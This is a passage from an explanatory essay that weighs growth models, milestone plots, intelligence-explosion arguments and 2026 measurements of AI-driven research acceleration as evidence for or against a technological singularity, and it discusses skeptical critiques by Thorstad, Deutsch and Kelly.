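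That tiny number assumes that the equation is correct and will continue to hold. The chance that the equation is wrong is much larger. Recent growth already fits it badly. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.6% a year. Starting from that rate, with B at 0.55 and no shocks, output would reach infinity in about 50 years, around 2070. To reach infinity by 2047, output would already have had to be growing by more than 6% a year in 2019.

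Roodman does not expect infinite output, which he says would conflict with the laws of physics. He takes the result as a warning that steady growth is harder to explain than economists assume. Standard models produce steady growth because their builders assume that something, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate. If every input instead depends on output, growth tends to keep accelerating or to collapse. When Roodman also lets the economy affect natural resources, output no longer becomes infinite, and explosive growth can turn into collapse. His model is therefore better evidence that the economy may be unstable than that it is heading for a singularity.

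### Milestones on a logarithmic plot

Some writers have tried to measure change as a whole, using lists of major events. According to Roodman, the French writer François Meyer was perhaps the first to describe this change as accelerating, in 1947. For human history he used four turning points: 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. The gaps are 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each about 40% as long as the one before. If the gaps kept shrinking at this rate, infinitely many turning points would occur before about 2180. This singularity is calculated from only four dates, and choosing one of them differently would move it.

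The physicist Theodore Modis published a much longer version in 2002. He collected lists of milestones from scientists and reference works, running from the Big Bang to the internet, and grouped nearby entries into 28 "canonical" milestones. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used similar lists in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he predicted a singularity in 2045. He plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, with both axes logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line.

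A list can produce this line even if the pace of events never changed. Suppose important events have always happened at a constant rate, but people are less likely to list an event the older it is, so that one twice as old is half as likely to appear. The list will then have about as many entries from 100 to 1,000 years ago as from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. With three entries for every tenfold step, typical ages would be 1,000, 464, 215 and 100 years. Each gap is about 54% of the age of the earlier event, so

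log(gap) = log(age) + log(0.54)

This is a straight line with a slope of 1, and it points to whatever year someone compiled the list. A historian in 1500 who remembered recent events better than old ones would have seen history speeding up towards 1500.

Kurzweil replied to the charge that he had picked convenient events by showing that 15 lists from different sources followed much the same trend. This is a good answer to the worry about his personal taste, but it does not rule out an illusion of distance. Everyone who made a list lived at about the same time and had better records of recent events, so the lists could share the same bias. A better test would use lists from different centuries. If the acceleration is real, they should all point to about the same future date, while an illusion of distance would make each list point to the time it was written.

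Modis's measure also has a problem, because he inferred the complexity that each milestone added instead of measuring it. He assumed that all milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the added complexity multiplied by the time until the next milestone. A shorter gap therefore means a larger jump in complexity by definition. Even so, Modis disagreed with Kurzweil about what the list implied. He preferred an S-shaped curve on which the pace of change peaked around the end of the twentieth century and would then decline.

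Some of the acceleration is certainly real, since Kremer's population figures show it too. The milestone plots just can't show how much.

### Harder ideas and levelling off

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured how much research it takes to keep progress going. The number of transistors on a computer chip had grown exponentially for decades, doubling about every two years, but they estimate that each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity for crops, medicines and the American economy as a whole.

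A common model in economics, which Ord also describes, shows what this means for a singularity. If L is the amount of research, and the number of researchers working at once does not reduce what each achieves, then

growth rate of A = constant × L × A^(−β)

When β is above zero, each advance makes the next one harder. With a fixed number of researchers, progress slows down. If their number grows exponentially, technology settles into exponential growth at the growth rate of research divided by β. Roodman cites Bloom and his colleagues' estimate that β is 3.1 for the whole American economy, so research would have to grow by 3.1% a year for technology to grow by 1%.

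A singularity is still possible if better technology leads to more research. If research effort L rises in proportion to A^γ, where A is the level of technology, then the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(γ−β), and growth is hyperbolic when γ is larger than β. Bloom's evidence concerns only β. Roodman makes a similar point with a fuller model in which output funds research. In his example, runaway growth in output is possible as long as the exponent for technology's effect on further research is above −9. He converts Bloom's results to an exponent of about −3, which meets this condition.

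For most of history, better technology led to more research because it fed more people, some of whom became inventors. That link weakened when richer families started having fewer children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that models with diminishing returns to research can therefore explain both the acceleration in the distant past and the lack of acceleration since about 1880. AI systems that do research could restore the link without population growth, but past growth curves cannot show whether they will.

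Physical limits are another reason for growth to slow. The simplest S-shaped curve, the logistic, adds a ceiling K to exponential growth:

dx/dt = a·x·(1 − x/K)

When x is at 1% of the ceiling K, growth is only 1% slower than the exponential, and at 10% it is 10% slower. The ceiling is therefore hard to detect in rough data until x is a large fraction of K. Ord notes that hyperbolic growth can also be the start of a curve that levels off. He still considers hyperbolic models useful if they describe a long stretch of the rise well, and treats the singularity as a sign that growth must stop following the model before that date. For population, Yakovenko expects this to happen when the time left before the singularity is about as long as a human life, because people cannot keep shortening the time it takes to grow up and have children.

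Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but argues that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. This has often been true in computing, but the pattern continues only if a suitable replacement turns up every time. Past success does not guarantee that, and nothing took over when population growth slowed.

### Faster is not the same as more organised

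Even a curve that correctly predicted explosive growth would not show that a new level of organisation was forming. Bacteria in fresh broth can double every 20 minutes without forming a multicellular organism, and an economy can double its output by making twice as many of the same things. The curves track one total, such as population or output, and do not measure whether the parts depend on one another, how they limit conflict or whether the whole reproduces.

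The best-known reorganisations of human life are also hard to see on these curves. When Roodman plots world output with both axes logarithmic, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as "gentle undulations" around a straight line. If the line continued upwards, researchers could not use it to predict another reorganisation, or even to tell that one had taken place.

Growth can also slow during a transition, so a count of cells can make the transition look like a failure. Snowflake yeast seems to grow less well than single cells when nothing selects for settling, and the evolved *Pseudomonas* mats contained fewer cells than their ancestors.

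## Recursive self-improvement and the question of higher kinds of intelligence

If AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, each improvement could speed up the next. This process, recursive self-improvement, does not require separate units to join. A single system could in principle keep improving until it was far more intelligent than any person or group, but it might still only do faster what people already do.

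### Good's argument, step by step

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence the singularity, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described several routes to it, including one in which large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence, much as supporters of the global brain expect.

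In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument as a series of premises. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as a human, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

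Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++, but he was cautious about dates. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and he qualified each premise to allow for wars, disasters or a decision to stop.

The first premise looks safer now than it did in 2010, since language models already do better than most people at many mental tasks, though not all. Chalmers defended the second by arguing that people will probably create AI with a method they can extend. Developers can add computing power or improve the training, whereas parents, who also produce human-level intelligence, cannot adjust the process to get a far more intelligent child. Genewein and colleagues add that people can run a program faster, give it more memory, and copy it along with everything it has learned. This makes at least a modest step beyond human level plausible.

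The third premise is the hardest to support. Chalmers relied on his proportionality thesis, the thesis that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he noted that the fairly small difference between Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they could design.

A small decline in these gains from one generation to the next would greatly change the outcome. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as capable as the first system. If the gains shrink by a tenth each time, to 9%, 8.1% and so on, no successor will be more than about 2.7 times as capable as the first. Good therefore assumed that the gains would not shrink like this when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and only measurement can show whether that assumption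 holds.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

Economists study this with the same model of research that they use for whole economies, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a system can do with a given amount of computing, and let R be the amount of research. Then

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × R^λ

where k is a constant and β again measures how much harder each advance makes the next. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work.

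Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. This gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if λ is greater than β, and more time if λ is smaller. In the table, the first doubling takes a year.

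| Doubling of efficiency | λ = 1, β = 0.8 | λ = 1, β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 14.8 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 18.2 months |
| Fourth | 7.9 months | 22.4 months |
| Fifth | 6.9 months | 27.6 months |

In the first case, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity after 7.7 years. In the second, each doubling takes about 23% longer, and progress gradually fades.

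Ord calls this a model of a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows but their quality stays the same. He considers it a lower bound on what could happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but in practice somebody has to design, train and test each new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and proves that capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large the gains in each generation.

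He illustrates the point with an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers do the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. They then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and the total time approaches four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, only five will have happened by the end of the fourth year. Computers would then be 32 times as fast as at the start, and their speed would keep doubling every three months.

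Ord thinks a lower limit of this kind is likely, since training a model or building a chip factory takes time. He describes a plausible sequence in which growth speeds up as AI takes over the research, continues for a while at a very fast but steady rate, and then levels off. This could still be dangerous, because if AI made research just ten times as fast, a decade of progress would arrive every year, even without a singularity.

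### Was the loop strong enough in 2026?

In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the loop. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. In their model, this happens when

(return to research) × (extra research per point of capability) × (points gained from better software) > 1

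The return to research compares how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. Each had roughly tripled every year, so they set the return at 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimated that multiplying software efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. The condition is then

1 × (extra research per point) × 6.5 > 1

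so each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. They think the engineers' answer was too high, and conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough but seemed to be getting stronger.

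Despite the gap between 9% and 15%, the loop could be on either side of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI software becomes ten times as efficient each year. Using ten instead of three roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below 9%. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

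Several things could also weaken recursive self-improvement later. AI researchers might need more computing for experiments than a company can buy, or lack the judgement to choose good projects. Some algorithms and chips also have little room to improve. A chip that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. Progress may then come in spurts that end when the easy improvements have been made.

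### What developers and evaluators measured

Anthropic's own figures show that AI does a large share of the company's routine work. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80% of the code it merged. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of AI and human decisions about what to do next in research. Its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. But writing code is only part of research, and more code does not mean that models improve faster.

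The best evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining data inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

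The result depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The benchmarks are mostly tasks with clear answers, and METR warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a commercial interest in appearing to make fast progress. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's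 work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would help others go faster.

The findings matter partly because Anthropic has promised stricter security by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in August the company's public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while a private version said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

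A doubling of the pace is not yet an intelligence explosion, because the loop needs each improvement in AI to speed up research further, and a single rise in pace does not establish that. Anthropic's computing power also kept growing throughout, and Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions critics who think spending on computers drives the company's progress. METR ruled out only that the growth in computing power had sped up, so its result does not show that progress would keep accelerating if computing power stayed the same, the condition Cunningham and colleagues tested.

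There are some signs of a continuing rise. Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with their best internal model, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a real doubling of productivity would pass the 15% threshold if the newer AI model were less than about 4.5 points better. But the staff's answers came from informal polls on Slack, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. The answers also describe how fast individuals work, which is different from the speed of the whole company.

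People still direct the work. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and for now it is probably the company, with its staff, models, computers and investors. The current process is therefore closer than Good's self-contained machine to the integration of people and machines. This may change, since METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role and found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months.

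### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) makes the fullest case for doubting that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have not provided it.

Part of his argument is that good ideas become harder to find, as they did in chip-making. He also expects physical limits on energy and materials, and bottlenecks, because a process speeds up only as much as its slowest essential part allows. He points out that enormous increases in computing power have often brought only steady improvement. Chess programs, for example, gained strength at a roughly constant rate while their computing power grew exponentially.

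Ideas can become harder to find while the number of AI researchers grows even faster. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that returns to research on AI software may be high enough for this growth to outweigh the increasing difficulty. The estimates of Cunningham and colleagues are close to the borderline, so Thorstad's general point about diminishing returns does not settle the matter.

Ord's discussion of chess weakens the last objection. Elo chess ratings are logarithmic, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent improve exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade. Nobody knows which of these measures is the better guide to a system's ability to do research.

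Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Naam (2026) also took the sceptical side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September, before METR published its figures. Those figures count against the strong sceptical view that AI would hardly speed up AI research. They do not show a system orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person, or give a good reason to expect one soon. Thorstad could accept everything METR found and still predict that the acceleration will end early.

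### Speed, numbers and quality

Suppose the loop did run for a long time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three forms that the result could take.

| Form | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | It does everything a human mind can do, but much faster | A simulated brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as a living one |
| Collective | Many smaller minds together far outperform any existing group | A vast, well-organised research institute |
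| Quality | It is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking | A mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond an ape's |

A mind running 10,000 times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. But Genewein and colleagues note that experiments on living things, economies or the weather often have to run in real time, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace them. The extra speed would help most in mathematics and programming, where most of the work is thought, and less in testing a drug that takes five years to show its effects.

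Like any group of agents, the collective form gains little from adding copies that make the same mistakes. But Bostrom suggests that if its members became increasingly integrated, the group might eventually become a single mind. This is the strongest form of the claim about integration, though he offers it as a possibility and does not say how much integration would be enough.

Vinge had already asked whether speed alone could produce quality. He imagined a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of its thinking would add up to one human insight. If he was right, some problems need a different sort of mind and not just more time. Bostrom adds that the three forms might lead to one another, because a fast mind or a large collective could spend its time designing a better mind. All three might then eventually achieve the same things, even though they would differ in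 what they could do directly.

### Deutsch and the limits of human understanding

Vinge assumes that a mind could stand above ours as ours stands above a dog's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that no such higher kind of intelligence is possible, because people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. In his view, an artificial mind could be faster or have more memory, but people can add to their own speed and memory by using computers.

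Deutsch models his argument on the universality of computers. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. A laptop and a supercomputer differ in speed and memory, but in principle they can perform the same calculations.

Two systems that can perform the same computations given enough time and memory can still differ greatly in what they can do in practice. A person with pencil and paper could carry out every step of a language model, but a model with 175 billion parameters needs about 350 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. At one operation per second without sleep, the person would need about 11,000 years to produce the first token, too long to hold a conversation.

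People also have trouble thinking about more than a few new things at once. Deutsch can reply that they get around this by writing things down and forming concepts, which let them treat something complicated as a single item. Once students understand derivatives, for example, they can use them without thinking through the definition each time. But somebody has to find the right concept first, and some results may not have a short explanation. In 1976, mathematicians proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, by having a computer check nearly 2,000 cases. People understand the strategy of the proof, but nobody can keep all the cases in mind.

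Computing something is also different from understanding it. The person with the pencil would eventually produce the right token without knowing what the model was doing or why it worked. So the universality of computers does not by itself prove that people can understand everything. Deutsch also needs the claim that the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, which is a conjecture.

Even if Deutsch is right, his claim allows very large differences in practice. Suppose an AI system finds a new theory every day and a capable person needs a year to learn each one. The person could understand any of the theories, but after a year would have learned only one, leaving the system 364 ahead. People deciding whether to trust the system's advice would be in much the same position as if they could never understand its theories.

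### What apes can and cannot tell us

The usual evidence that a modest change in a mind can have enormous results is the comparison between humans and other apes. Our brains are about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and share most of the same structures. Yet people have built cities and travelled to the Moon, while wild chimpanzees live much as their ancestors did. Chimpanzees seem unlikely to discover calculus, however many of them there are and however long they have.

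But this compares a single ape with a person who has inherited the work of thousands of generations. Esther Herrmann and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2007, when they gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but much better at learning from others. The study suggests that learning from one another accounts for much of the difference between the species. It does not show that adult humans and chimpanzees reason equally well, because the children were still developing.

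People with brains as large as ours have existed for some 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Larger brains were evidently not enough without a change in how people were connected, which let populations keep and improve what they knew.

The comparison with apes shows that a difference in degree can open up activities that were completely closed before. It cannot show that another such step exists above us, because there is only one known case, and if Deutsch is right, that case was the arrival of universal explanation, which happens once. It also cannot show how large a gap a given improvement in AI would produce. AI systems have already inherited language and shared learning from us, so if these made most of the difference between humans and apes, a better model might add less than the comparison suggests.

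### Many abilities and no single scale

The idea of higher intelligence assumes that minds can be ranked. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that they cannot be, because intelligence consists of many abilities that vary separately. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts, which few people could do. Today's AI systems are also good at some tasks and poor at others. Researchers do not agree on what to measure. François Chollet, for example, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how many it already has.

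Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among Genewein's co-authors, proposed a single scale in 2007. They would average a system's performance over every task that a computer could set:

intelligence = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × expected score on the task

Here K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves a task's weight, so simple tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate the total, and the length of a program depends on the programming language.

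That choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose system X scores 0.9 on one task and 0.3 on another, while system Y scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the first task's program is two bits shorter, that task gets four times the weight, and X has the higher weighted average, 0.78 to 0.56. If a different language makes the second task's program two bits shorter, Y has the higher average, 0.74 to 0.42.

Some comparisons do not need weights, though, because a system that was better than another at every task would score higher on any reasonable scale. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence in roughly this way, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts across virtually all fields. The experts have ten years and the technology of 2010, while the system takes perhaps a tenth of the time. Kelly's objection does not rule out such a system, but it is a good reason to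 doubt that progress on one kind of task will carry over to all the others.

Even a measure that rises to infinity may describe a limited ability. METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs before it fails. A system that stopped making mistakes on that kind of task would have an infinite horizon, but it might still be poor at learning from little data or inventing anything new.

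The feedback loop does not require AI to be better than humans at everything, either. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate alone. They expect this to happen first in areas such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.
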